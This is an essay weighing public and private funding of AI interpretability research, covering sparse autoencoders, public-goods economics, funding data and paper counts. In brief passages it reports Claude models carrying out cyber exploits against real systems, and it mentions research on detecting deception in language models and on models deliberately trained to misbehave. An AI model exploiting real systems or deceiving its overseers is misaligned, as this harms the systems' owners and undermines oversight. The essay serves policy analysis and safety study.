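# Should governments fund AI interpretability research, or will developers pay for it?

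## What interpretability research produces and who pays for it

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour, chiefly by examining its internal computations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that the units of a network could come to encode recognisable concepts. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found that an image-recognition network detected edges in its early layers and more complex patterns in its deeper ones. Researchers have since turned to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reconstruct a network's internal mechanisms.

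Some people think governments should fund interpretability research because its benefits spread so widely that companies will fund too little of it themselves. Others think frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), will pay for it because they need it for their own business. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, takes the first view and argues for federal funding on the ground that industry may pass over research with no immediate commercial return. Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic, gives some support to the second view in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which says the company increasingly needs interpretability to understand and catch misbehaviour in its current models.

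### Weights, activations and training

A language model is a calculation that turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every word that might come next. The weights are the learned numbers that define the model, often hundreds of billions of them, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input, so they change with the input. In a spreadsheet, the weights would be the constants in the formulas and the activations would be the values in the cells between the input and the result.

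A training program sets a model's weights. The developer chooses the layout of the calculation, a body of text and a measure of error, and the weights start out random. The program has the model predict the next word of a passage, compares the prediction with the real word, and works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. This process keeps whatever weights predict well, whether or not anyone could explain what they do. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

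Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers have to design the training process but don't have to understand the model it produces. A company can therefore sell a model without paying for the research needed to understand it.

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing whether the description is right. The first step is hard because single activations, the obvious choice of parts, are unsuitable. One activation often responds to several unrelated things, such as legal language and the colour green. The leading explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have activations.

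### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one tool for separating those concepts. It is a small network that researchers train to represent a model's activations using a few features at a time from a large set. A feature is a direction in the activations that seems to stand for one concept.

Suppose a model had only three activations at some point in its calculation, and that their values were (3.1, 3.9, 2.0) when it processed the word "Paris" in a question. Suppose also that an SAE had already learned five features, each with its own direction. There are deliberately more features than activations.

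| Feature | Direction | Strength on this input |
|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| City | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Question | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Paris | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 |
| Computer code | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | 0 |

The first half of the SAE (the encoder) takes in the three activations. For each feature, it multiplies them by learned numbers, adds the results and a fixed offset, and replaces any negative total with zero. Here two features are active and the other three are zero. The second half (the decoder) multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds the results: 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). This is close to the original activations, with a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

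The SAE could have rebuilt the activations perfectly by switching on "France" at 3.1, "city" at 3.9 and "question" at 2. Training discourages this. In the classic version, the quantity that training tries to make small is

squared error + λ × (sum of the feature strengths),

where λ sets the price of using features. With λ at 0.1, the two-feature answer costs 0.02 + 0.1 × 7 = 0.72, and the perfect three-feature answer costs 0 + 0.1 × 9 = 0.90. The SAE gives up a little accuracy for a shorter description, and the shorter description is also the more informative one for a human reader. Some newer designs drop the price and simply keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

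A real SAE takes in thousands of activations and has tens of thousands to millions of unlabeled features. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. They can then turn the feature up or down inside the model and check whether the output changes as the label implies. All of this requires access to the activations. Outsiders have that access for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but generally not for models that companies keep on their own servers.

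Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have known faults. Barez and colleagues describe features that never switch on, features that duplicate one another, and sets of features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. Researchers still use SAEs, and a research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool". But a list of SAE features is not a finished explanation of a model.

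### What the research produces

SAEs also show that an interpretability project can produce several different things, which arguments about funding should treat separately. One is a general method, such as the procedure for training an SAE, which works on any model with activations to study. Barez and colleagues trace SAEs to research on sparse coding from the 1990s, well before large language models existed.

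A trained SAE is a narrower product because its features fit the activations of only one model, usually at one layer. But it saves people who study that model the computing cost of training their own. A third output is software, which includes programs that record activations, train SAEs or display features, and teaching material such as the code notebooks that Barez and colleagues released with their survey.

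Interpretability research also produces findings about individual closed models. Lindsey describes Anthropic's investigations into incidents in which its Claude models carried out cyber exploits against real systems, where much depended on what the model was "thinking" at the time. Outsiders can read the conclusions but cannot repeat the measurements without the weights, and the findings may not hold for another company's model.

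The last output is trained people. A doctoral student who spends four years studying open-weight models can take those skills to a developer, a start-up or a government institute, and whoever paid for the training has no right to decide where the student works.

Four terms from economics recur in the argument over funding:

- A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which others cannot easily be excluded, as with a published method for training SAEs.
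- A spillover is a benefit or harm from research that falls on people other than those who paid for it, as when a university group finds a flaw in an open-weight model with a technique that a developer paid to invent.
- Funded research is additional if nobody would have done it, or published it, without the funding, as when a grant pays for SAEs on a model that no company had any reason to study.
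- Crowding out happens when public money replaces private spending, or only raises researchers' pay, as it would if a developer cut its interpretability team because a government had begun to fund the same experiments.

Of the five outputs, published methods and openly released software are the closest to public goods, and an unpublished finding about a closed model is the furthest.

### Who pays, and how much

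The money comes from developers, venture investors, philanthropies and governments. For none of them is there a reliable annual figure for interpretability alone.

Frontier developers do not publish interpretability budgets, so outsiders count staff instead. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post from September 2025, lists ten interpretability organisations with 122 full-time staff between them. Anthropic has 40 of these, the start-up Goodfire 29, the research organisation Transluce 15, and David Bau's university group 12. The post files each organisation under a single heading, which distorts the figures for other developers. It counts 30 people at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, all under other kinds of safety research, although Google DeepMind has a mechanistic interpretability team. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes that team's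 change of strategy.

The post's author based the counts on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and called the results "an intuitive guess". One reader replied that Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. Another noted that the author's revisions had always been upward and suggested a current undercount of 50 to 100 per cent. Other counts are also rough. Shallow Review's *Other interpretability*, an entry in a catalogue of research agendas, lists between 30 and 60 full-time staff for one miscellaneous group of interpretability projects. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson also had only a rough estimate of safety staffing, by which spending on safety looked negligible compared with spending on more powerful systems.

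Estimating spending from headcount requires another guess. If each of the 40 people on Anthropic's interpretability team cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, a round number chosen only for illustration, the team would cost $40 million a year. Computing alone could push the true figure well above that.

Venture investment is easier to see because start-ups announce it. Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting and editing models, raised $7 million in August 2024, according to Deng's *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (2024). It raised another $50 million in April 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work with largely machine-written entries. In February 2026, Goodfire announced a further $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The three rounds total $207 million. Goodfire can spend that money over several years, and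 on sales and products as well as research, so the total is not comparable to an annual budget.

Philanthropies report large and fast-growing sums for AI safety as a whole. Coefficient Giving, the biggest of them, reports totals of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026 for technical safety, security and building up the field (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a smaller grantmaker, gives 2025 figures for eight funders that add up to about $566 million, with some money counted twice where one funder gives through another. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is $409 million, rather than $351 million, because it adds up two of the funder's public grant lists, which cover a different range of work.

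It is unclear how much of this money goes to interpretability. Some individual grants can be identified, such as the $743,500 for Christopher Potts's interpretability research at Stanford in April 2025, listed in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research*. Larger grants are harder to classify. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that Timaeus, one of the ten interpretability organisations in the 2025 headcount, started with $143,000 from Manifund's donors and later merged with a new organisation called Resolution. Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving for "rigorous alignment research", or work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some of that money may fund interpretability, but the announcement does not break it down.

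Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has an interpretability programme that supports academics and nonprofits. It includes a contest in which some teams try to detect deception by language models without knowing what to look for. The call for proposals, *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences*, requires interim and final reports from grantees. By 1 November 2026 the foundation had named no winners. Manifund estimates that it gave $10 million to AI safety as a whole in 2025 and will give $20 million in 2026.

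Government money, too, usually comes through programmes that cover several subjects. According to Manifund, AI Forge, a joint scheme of the US military's research agency DARPA and the civilian National Science Foundation, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million over one year for work on interpretability, control, robustness or assurance. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that pools money from government, companies and philanthropy. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. Eric Schmidt is both a philanthropic funder and a private investor, since he also invested in Goodfire.

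Estimates of global spending have all these problems too. Longterm Wiki puts annual spending on interpretability at $50–100 million on one page and $75–150 million on another. The evidence for the first estimate includes a Goodfire funding round, which mixes capital raised with money spent. A few well-equipped teams could spend more than the low end of either range, and neither estimate is reliable enough to show whether the world spends too little or plenty.

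The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, while private investment in AI in the United States was more than $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A national commission had recommended in 2021 that the federal figure reach $16 billion by 2025.

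The two numbers measure different things. The federal figure covers research and development, while private investment also pays for data centres, sales staff and running products. The usual measures of private investment count money that investors put into companies, but not what a firm like Google spends from its own revenue. The periods also differ, since fiscal year 2025 ran from October 2024 to September 2025. The federal figure excludes defence, so it leaves out DARPA, one of the two agencies behind AI Forge. CSIS treats public and private funding as complements, with public money going mostly to early-stage ideas and private money mostly to late-stage research and commercialisation. It names interpretability as a field where the return to any one company is limited in the short term. But neither of its totals lists interpretability separately, so the ratio of 33 to 1 does not show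 how funding for this field is split between private and public sources.

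## Economic theory: when would too little be done?

To judge whether interpretability spending is too low, we need to know how much would be enough, not just how much is spent. Economists usually consider a project worth doing if its total benefit to everyone exceeds its cost. A company compares the cost only with its own benefit, so no company does a project that is worth doing overall but not worth it to any one company.

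### Why companies undersupply some research

Paul Samuelson gave the theory of public goods its modern form in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* quotes his statement that "each individual's consumption of such a good leads to no subtractions" from what others consume. The value of such a good is therefore the sum of what all its users would pay for it. In 1959, Richard Musgrave added the second half of the definition, which is that people who do not pay are difficult to exclude.

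Goods like these are hard to sell. *The Free Rider Problem*, another entry in the encyclopedia, explains that serving an extra user costs the supplier nothing, so the efficient price is zero, but hardly anyone has a reason to supply the good at that price. If the supplier also cannot exclude people who don't pay, each user does best by waiting for somebody else to pay.

Richard Nelson applied this reasoning to basic research in a 1959 paper. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) recalled arguing that companies spending their own money would not do much basic research and that governments should pay most of the cost. He had also thought that universities should do the work, because their researchers had more reason than companies to publish.

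Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons for expecting companies to invest too little in research. One is risk, since nobody can predict what a research project will find. Nobody will insure a company against failure either, because the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed. A large company with many small projects can spread the risk, but only partly.

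Another reason is that inventors can collect only a fraction of what their results are worth. Arrow's example is a metal that turns out to resist high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that property benefits from the discovery, as do a second inventor who tests related metals and the people who use what that inventor finds. No patent law could let the first inventor charge them all. Similarly, a published method for training SAEs benefits people who apply it to their own models, people who improve it, and people who use the improvements.

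Arrow's last reason is that the same information can serve any number of users, so any price above zero prevents some worthwhile uses. Buyers also cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. He expected underinvestment to be worst in basic research, whose only use is in further research. He also saw that a company can profit from a discovery by keeping it secret, but then no one else can use it.

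He concluded that "the government or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria" would have to pay for research if society was to get the right amount. A philanthropy also fits that description, so the theory supports non-commercial funding in general. How much of that funding should come from taxpayers depends partly on how much donors already give.

Nelson later qualified the argument. He had assumed that basic researchers have little interest in practical uses, but his study of the transistor changed his mind. Much basic research starts from a practical puzzle, and he put computer science among the fields where this is common. An interpretability researcher at a developer may begin by investigating why a model misbehaved and end up discovering something about language models in general. Companies have more reason to pay for such research than for research with no application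 in view.

### How advocates apply the theory

Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, which researches innovation policy, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in October 2023 that companies naturally put less time into a general understanding of how models make decisions than into finding commercial applications. Watney (2023), in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, acknowledged that the private sector was already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. He still listed interpretability first among four priorities for federal funding and suggested an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, though he called the analogy imperfect.

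Watney cited an early sign of progress, a paper on SAEs that Anthropic researchers had published that month. This example is awkward for his argument because a company had paid for a general method and then given it away. It doesn't refute him, since the theory predicts too little research, not none. But advocates of public funding therefore have to identify what companies leave undone.

In March 2025, four researchers sent the US government a submission for its AI Action Plan, titled *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025). They asked for sustained funding for interpretability, dedicated computing resources, and a working group on standards. Their main argument was about American leadership. They compared today's closed AI companies to AOL, which controlled internet access for millions of people and then lost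 out to companies such as Google that made the web's contents easier to use. They predicted that the future leaders of the AI industry will be the companies that make AI understandable.

If that is right, companies have a strong commercial reason to fund interpretability themselves, which weakens the public-good case. Bau and colleagues answer that newcomers cannot access the internals of leading American models and so cannot safely invest. But this is mainly an argument for opening up access to models, which a grant alone would not provide.

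Some of the four also stood to gain from their recommendations. Tom McGrath is chief scientist and co-founder of Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, and the submission asked for grants to private as well as academic researchers. David Bau directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research facility that the submission named as a recipient. The submission discloses both roles, which are a reason to check its argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

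The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) memo is the most specific about methods. Besides grants, FAS suggests prizes, tax credits for companies that do interpretability research or adopt interpretable AI, and promises by federal agencies to be early buyers. FAS also lists research milestones that AI companies have already reached, and says the government may need to know more about which companies are doing enough. That information would matter most for tax credits, because companies receive them even for research they would have done anyway.

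CSIS makes the general point that even companies investing heavily in AI do less research than would be best for society. None of these advocates estimates how much of the benefit of interpretability research goes to others rather than to the companies that do it. Without at least a rough estimate, the theory can't show whether a subsidy is justified, as a small example illustrates.

### A worked example

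Suppose an interpretability project costs 10 units of money. Three developers would each gain 4 from the result, and everyone else would gain 6 in total. The benefits add up to 18, so the project is worth doing. But a developer that paid for it alone would spend 10 to gain 4, so none would do so. A grant of 10 would produce 18 of benefit that would not otherwise exist.

Now suppose that A would gain 12, perhaps because the project would fix a fault in its best-selling product. A would pay the full cost of 10 and still gain 2, even if B, C and everyone else benefited without contributing. The economist Mancur Olson called a group like this "privileged", meaning that at least one member gains enough to justify paying the whole cost. A subsidy would add nothing here, because A would fund the project anyway.

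Finally, suppose that A gains 12 if it keeps the result secret but only 9 if it publishes, because publication helps its rivals. A still does the research but keeps the result secret. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) lists this kind of competitive disadvantage, from exposing a company's model internals, among the risks of interpretability.

| Case | A's gain | B and C's gain | Everyone else's gain | Total | A's gain minus the cost of 10 |
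|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three developers gain equally | 4 | 8 | 6 | 18 | −6 |
| A gains most, and publishing costs it nothing | 12 | 8 | 6 | 26 | 2 |
| A keeps the result secret | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| A publishes at a cost to itself | 9 | 8 | 6 | 23 | −1 |

A is better off by 3 if it keeps the secret. If A were paid just over 3 to publish, it would do so, and B, C and everyone else would gain 14 in total. After subtracting the 3 that A loses by publishing, society would be 11 better off.

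A research grant with no conditions would do much worse. Even if the government gave A the full 10, A would keep the result secret, because secrecy would still be worth 3 more to it than publication. A grant of 10 that required publication would work, but would cost about three times as much as necessary. Grants are therefore better suited to projects that nobody would otherwise do, and payments for disclosure to results that a company already has, or will soon have, and would rather not share.

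B and C would gain 8 between them, so in principle they could buy the result from A. But they cannot tell what it is worth until A reveals it, a problem known as Arrow's paradox. The government would have the same problem. It would also have to guess whether A meant to keep the result secret, since a company that had always planned to publish could ask for payment too.

### Which outputs are public goods?

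The example treats a project's result as one thing, but interpretability research produces several things, and companies can keep some of them private more easily than others. Economists use the term "club good" for something that many people can use at once but that its owner can stop others from using, such as a film in a cinema.

| Output | Can many people use it at once? | Can the owner exclude others? | Type of good |
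|---|---|---|---|
| General method | Yes | Only by secrecy or a patent | Public good once published |
| SAE trained on an open-weight model | Yes | Yes, by withholding the file | Public good once released |
| Software and teaching material | Yes | Yes, by withholding it or charging | Public good if free to all, otherwise a club good |
| Finding about a closed model | Yes | Yes | Club good with one member until published |
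| Trained researcher | No | Yes, while the researcher stays | Private good, with some spillovers |

A general method is the hardest of these to keep secret. Arrow observed that using information productively tends to reveal it, and that people take it with them when they change jobs. A rival may need only a few sentences from a former employee to reproduce a training technique. Findings about a closed model are easier to protect because outsiders cannot inspect the model. Even if an SAE trained on a closed model leaked, it would be of little use to anyone without the model's activations.

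A researcher's time is a private good in the economic sense, because an hour spent at Anthropic can't also be spent at a university. But trained people can leave, so employers have a reason to spend too little on training and to hire people others have trained. A government that pays for doctoral students may therefore help the field even if most of them end up at developers.

A published result is not always a public good, because a patent can restrict its use. In 1959 Nelson assumed that nobody could patent the findings of basic research, but he later described how a company used patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to restrict other people's research on them. A patent on an interpretability technique could in principle restrict research in a similar way.

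Most of the outputs in the table become public goods only when someone decides to release them, and a funder can require release as a condition of funding. The government can also turn a would-be commercial product into a public good by paying for a free version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

### Would developers pay anyway?

Only a few companies train frontier models. If interpretability makes models more reliable, those companies will get a large part of the benefit through higher sales, so they may not need help paying for the research.

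Arrow argued that a company with no competitors has less to gain from an invention than an inventor in a competitive industry, even though it might capture more of the invention's value. Suppose such a company makes a profit of 5 a year and an invention would raise this to 8, a gain of only 3. In a competitive industry where nobody was making a profit, an outside inventor who licensed the same invention might collect the full 8. Frontier developers compete with one another, so they are not monopolists, but any company whose product already sells well without being understood has less reason to study it than a newcomer would.

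Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a similar result for safety spending in general, using a mathematical model of a supply chain. One company provides a language model, and several competing companies build products on it. Competition tends to push the product companies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The company that provides the model may spend too little, because it is not fully paid for the benefits its safety work creates further down the chain. For closed models, this company also controls access to the weights, so the shortfall would arise where the opportunities for interpretability research are best.

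However, a developer may pay for a whole project even when it captures less than half of the benefit, as A does when it gains 12 out of 26. Large spillovers therefore do not prove that a project needs a subsidy. Developers may also fund a lot of interpretability research and still not fund enough, since they can be expected to do the projects that pay for themselves and leave others undone. The most likely gaps are work that helps a competitor as much as the company paying for it, such as checking published results on other companies' models, and work that might make the company's own product look bad.

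### Could developers share the cost?

With so few developers, an agreement to share costs looks feasible. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, but a thousand people will each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

In the original example, the three developers would gain 4 each, or 12 in total, from a project that costs 10. If they split the cost equally, each would pay about 3.3 and come out about 0.7 ahead. None of them could benefit without paying, because if one refused, the other two would have to pay 5 each for a gain of 4 and would drop the project. A contract that took effect only if all three signed would get the research done without public money.

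Such a contract would still be hard to negotiate, since each developer could hold out for a smaller share. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that the leading companies should work together on safety research, but describes them as "private companies with an incentive to beat out competitors". Laboratory experiments give some grounds for optimism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when researchers give people money and let them contribute to a shared fund, total contributions are typically 40 to 60 per cent of the ideal amount. Contributions rise when people can talk face to face, but fall as the game goes on. The players are often students playing for small sums, so the results are only a loose guide to how AI companies would behave.

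A bigger problem is that a consortium counts only its members' gains. If each developer gained 3 instead of 4, the three would gain 9 in total and would not spend 10, even though everyone else would gain 6, making the project worthwhile overall. The members might also share the results only among themselves, which would create a club good. Public money could cover the gap in exchange for open publication. Watney proposed joint funds of this kind, financed by government agencies, philanthropies and AI companies. He noted that OpenAI's grant programme for defensive cybersecurity was $1 million, which he considered far too small to shape the field.

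### Liability and rules instead of subsidies

Interpretability benefits the public partly by helping to avoid harm from unsafe AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that many harms fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to invest in preventing them. Its example is an AI system used to make sexual images of someone without consent, where the product's price does not reflect the harm to the victim. Economists often recommend correcting such a problem at its source, by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Companies would then have their own reason to prevent it, and taxpayers would not have to bear the cost.

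This approach also lets a developer choose the cheapest way to reduce harm, which might be to test a model's outputs, restrict who can use it or delay its release. If one of these works better than interpretability, a subsidy for interpretability would direct money to a less effective method.

But liability would still give developers no reason to count the benefit to their rivals. In the original example, suppose the 6 that everyone else gains is harm avoided, 2 from each developer's models. A law that made developers pay for all such harm would raise each one's gain from the project from 4 to 6. That is still less than the cost of 10, so none of them would do it alone. Two could now split the cost and each come out 1 ahead, but the third would gain 6 without paying anything, so each would rather be the third.

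Courts would also struggle to assign liability for harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies these as the harms that companies have least incentive to prevent. Rules that require a particular standard avoid some of this difficulty, but they can either encourage or discourage interpretability research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note that companies might need interpretability to show that they comply with a regulation, but might also avoid the research for fear that progress would bring in burdensome rules sooner.

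*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes combining liability with cost-sharing by legally requiring AI companies to buy insurance from a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. This would in effect force the companies into a joint venture on safety research, because the mutual would have a reason to pay for work that reduced claims across all its members. The paper still describes public grants as essential for exploratory safety research, where, it argues, spillovers and high upfront costs probably lead to underinvestment.

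### Spillovers that may be harmful

The argument for subsidies assumes that the spillovers of interpretability are good, but some might not be. Delaney, Guest and Williams point out that a better understanding of models could speed up the science behind them and make it easier to design more useful systems. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast to be safe would count this as a harm. If the effect on everyone else in the original example were −6 instead of 6, the total benefit would fall from 18 to 6, and a project costing 10 would not be worth doing.

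Research can also mislead the public about how safe AI is. Sharkey and colleagues describe how the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against AI regulation in 2023 by falsely claiming that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem.

Bau and colleagues see faster progress as a benefit, since they want interpretability to make American AI more powerful. The two sides disagree about whether more capable AI is desirable, which the theory of public goods can't settle. But their disagreement affects where public money would do the most good. Developers have commercial reasons to fund interpretability research that improves their products, so a subsidy for it is more likely to pay for work they would have done anyway. That research is also the most likely to speed up capabilities. The case for public money is stronger for research that helps outsiders detect dangerous behaviour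 and does little to improve a product.

### Government failure

Even if a market does too little research, a government may not do better. The government has to choose projects, and Arrow thought choosing contracts was a more serious problem than deciding how to pay for them. He cited C. J. Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, who thought governments were biased against risky research and centralised decisions too much.

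Hitch gave an example in a comment on the chapter. Before the Second World War, companies that wanted to sell a new combat aircraft to the US Army built prototypes with their own money, and the Army tested them and bought the best. Prototypes later became so expensive that the Air Force chose among drawings and estimates instead. Companies made optimistic promises, the Air Force tended to favor the most optimistic, and the resulting contracts were sometimes unrealistic enough to cause long delays.

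A grant committee also judges promises, and in interpretability it has little other evidence. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), the field lacks clear signals of success and rewards researchers too little for showing that their methods have practical value. If a government recruits its reviewers from the same field, they may also give practical value too little weight. Watney suggested adding technical leaders from industry to review panels. They would know more about what works in practice, but some of their employers would have a commercial interest in the outcome.

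Poor project selection can cancel the gain from a subsidy. Suppose an agency pays 10 for each project, and some projects turn out to be worth 18 and the rest nothing. If half the projects it funds are worth 18, the average benefit is 9, which is less than the cost. The programme breaks even when about 56 per cent of them are worth 18.

Prizes, which FAS recommends, would restore some of the discipline of the old aircraft competitions, because the government would pay only for results. But researchers would have to cover their own costs and bear the risk of failure, which favours rich companies over university groups. Arrow advised starting with a wide variety of studies and dropping the less promising ones as evidence comes in, which suggests many small grants rather than a few large ones.

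*Expert Survey* (2025), which covers research priorities in AI reliability and security, suggests that funders neglect some areas because they do not know a gap exists. Money may not be the obstacle in those cases, and a government could fix the problem cheaply by publishing a list of gaps.

Speed also matters, and FAS asks for grants that are "fast and flexible". If a developer would have done a project within a year without a grant, and the funding agency takes a year to award one, the public has paid for the research without getting it any sooner.

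## Counts of papers and surveys of experts: is interpretability neglected?

Economic theory predicts that developers will leave some worthwhile interpretability research undone, but not how much. Researchers have looked for this shortfall by counting papers and asking experts where more money would help. A paper count shows only how much people publish on one subject compared with others, so a field could produce a quarter of all safety papers and still deserve more money.

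### What the leading companies published

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams collected the technical papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search an online archive for relevant words in paper titles, keeping the papers whose first author worked at one of the three companies. They put each paper in the one category that fitted it best.

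The corrected version of the study, from late September 2024, covers 80 papers. Nineteen (24 per cent) are on mechanistic interpretability, the second-largest category. An earlier version covered 61, with 17 (28 per cent) on interpretability. The corrected text still gives Anthropic's share as "12 out of the 17 papers", which seems to be left over from the earlier count. Anthropic's exact share of the 19 is therefore unclear, but it was probably more than half.

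Judging by these numbers, the three companies don't seem to have been ignoring interpretability, but the field seems to have depended heavily on Anthropic. In the earlier count, Anthropic published 12 papers in two and a half years, while Google DeepMind and OpenAI together published five.

### Why a company would do this research

Delaney, Guest and Williams also asked what commercial reasons a company has to work on each kind of safety. They looked at reputation, regulation and usefulness.

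They expected interpretability to do little for a company's reputation with customers, most of whom would never notice it. But it helps with hiring, because engineers and researchers notice impressive work.

The prospect of regulation could make companies more or less willing to fund interpretability research. A company may hold back if it fears that better tools will bring stricter rules. For example, a government might forbid driverless cars from considering the age or race of pedestrians when a crash is unavoidable, and a carmaker would struggle to show that it complied without looking inside the model. But if such rules are coming anyway, a company that already understands its models has an advantage over its rivals.

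The benefit to a company's products is indirect, because nobody knows in advance which improvements the research will lead to, but it could be large.

None of these incentives is obviously strong enough to explain 19 papers. Delaney, Guest and Williams suggest that the total may instead reflect the "values and history" of Anthropic. If so, the total is weak evidence of what companies in general will pay for, and a change of leadership or strategy at one company could end much of the research being published. The researchers left values out of their formal analysis, partly because companies may become more driven by profit as the sums at stake grow.

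According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every frontier developer now has a team whose job is to work out what its own AI is doing. That makes it harder to attribute the whole field to one company's culture, although the teams may be small, and some developers have changed what theirs work on.

Delaney, Guest and Williams named three areas that might progress slowly without outside money:

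- multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from AI systems interacting with one another
- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them
- safety by design, which looks for kinds of AI that are safer from the start

Interpretability is not on the list, and the study found no incentive that would make companies do much less of it in future. This is the study's best evidence that developers will pay, but it is limited. The study did not consider how promising each area was, and it warns funders not to choose projects based on its results alone.

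Delaney, Guest and Williams also want governments and philanthropists to fund safety evaluations, which test whether a model is dangerous, however much companies already spend on them. Companies have good reasons to develop these tests, they argue, but also a reason to make them easy to pass. They do not extend this argument to interpretability, but it seems to apply when a company inspects its own model and reports finding no sign of deception.

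### What paper counts miss

A company may keep research unpublished because it would help competitors or foreign governments, or because writing a paper takes time. In a forum discussion of a later project, *How much of AI labs research is safety*, one commenter argued that frontier developers rarely publish anything that improves their best models, so nobody can work out their mix of research from public data. The commenter thought many developers were still good about publishing commercially useful safety work.

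Secrecy also affects some subjects more than others. Delaney, Guest and Williams point out that publishing interpretability research is fairly unproblematic, whereas publishing research on defending models against attack can help the attackers. Suppose a company finished ten projects in each area and published eight on interpretability but only four on defence. A paper count would show twice as much interpretability research, although the amounts were equal. So the 24 per cent may overstate interpretability's share of the companies' safety research, even though the companies did more interpretability research than the 19 papers show.

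The count also depends on the search rules. The earlier version found no papers on multi-agent safety, although DeepMind had a team on the subject and had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems. The search excluded those papers for reasons such as a first author from another institution or a title without the right keywords. It could exclude interpretability papers in the same way, for example when a university student is first author on a project with a developer. A count also gives the same weight to a small experiment and a year's work by a large team.

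### What newer counts add

Later counts cover many more papers but do not repeat the comparison of the three companies. The largest is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. A language model classified each paper as safety or non-safety from its title and abstract, then sorted the safety papers into 17 categories. Safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of the total in 2019 to 6.1 per cent in 2025 and 8.3 per cent in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. Interpretability was the largest safety category over the whole period.

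However, *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that the share of safety papers on interpretability and related work on understanding models fell from 55.9 per cent in 2020 to 32.5 per cent in 2025. Over the same years, the share on a group of subjects that includes robustness and defence against attacks rose from 18 to 60 per cent. The shift followed the spread of chatbots, which gave people more reason to attack and protect models.

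The number of interpretability papers appears to have grown even though their share of safety papers fell. The conference count includes 26 safety papers from 2020 and 744 from 2025. Applying the shares from *Whose Safety?* to those totals gives about 15 interpretability papers in 2020 and 240 in 2025. These estimates are rough because the two projects may define safety and choose conferences differently, and with so few papers in 2020, the starting share could easily have been quite different. But only a very large error could hide a decline.

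*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined papers up to March 2025, looking at companies and universities separately. It found that company research on safety and reliability was concentrated in model testing and alignment, both growing quickly. That fits the idea that companies favour work they can use on their next product. However, its categories differ too much from those of Delaney, Guest and Williams to show whether interpretability's share within companies has changed.

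Based on these figures, interpretability does not lack attention. It could still be neglected if researchers are studying the wrong things.

### Which models researchers study

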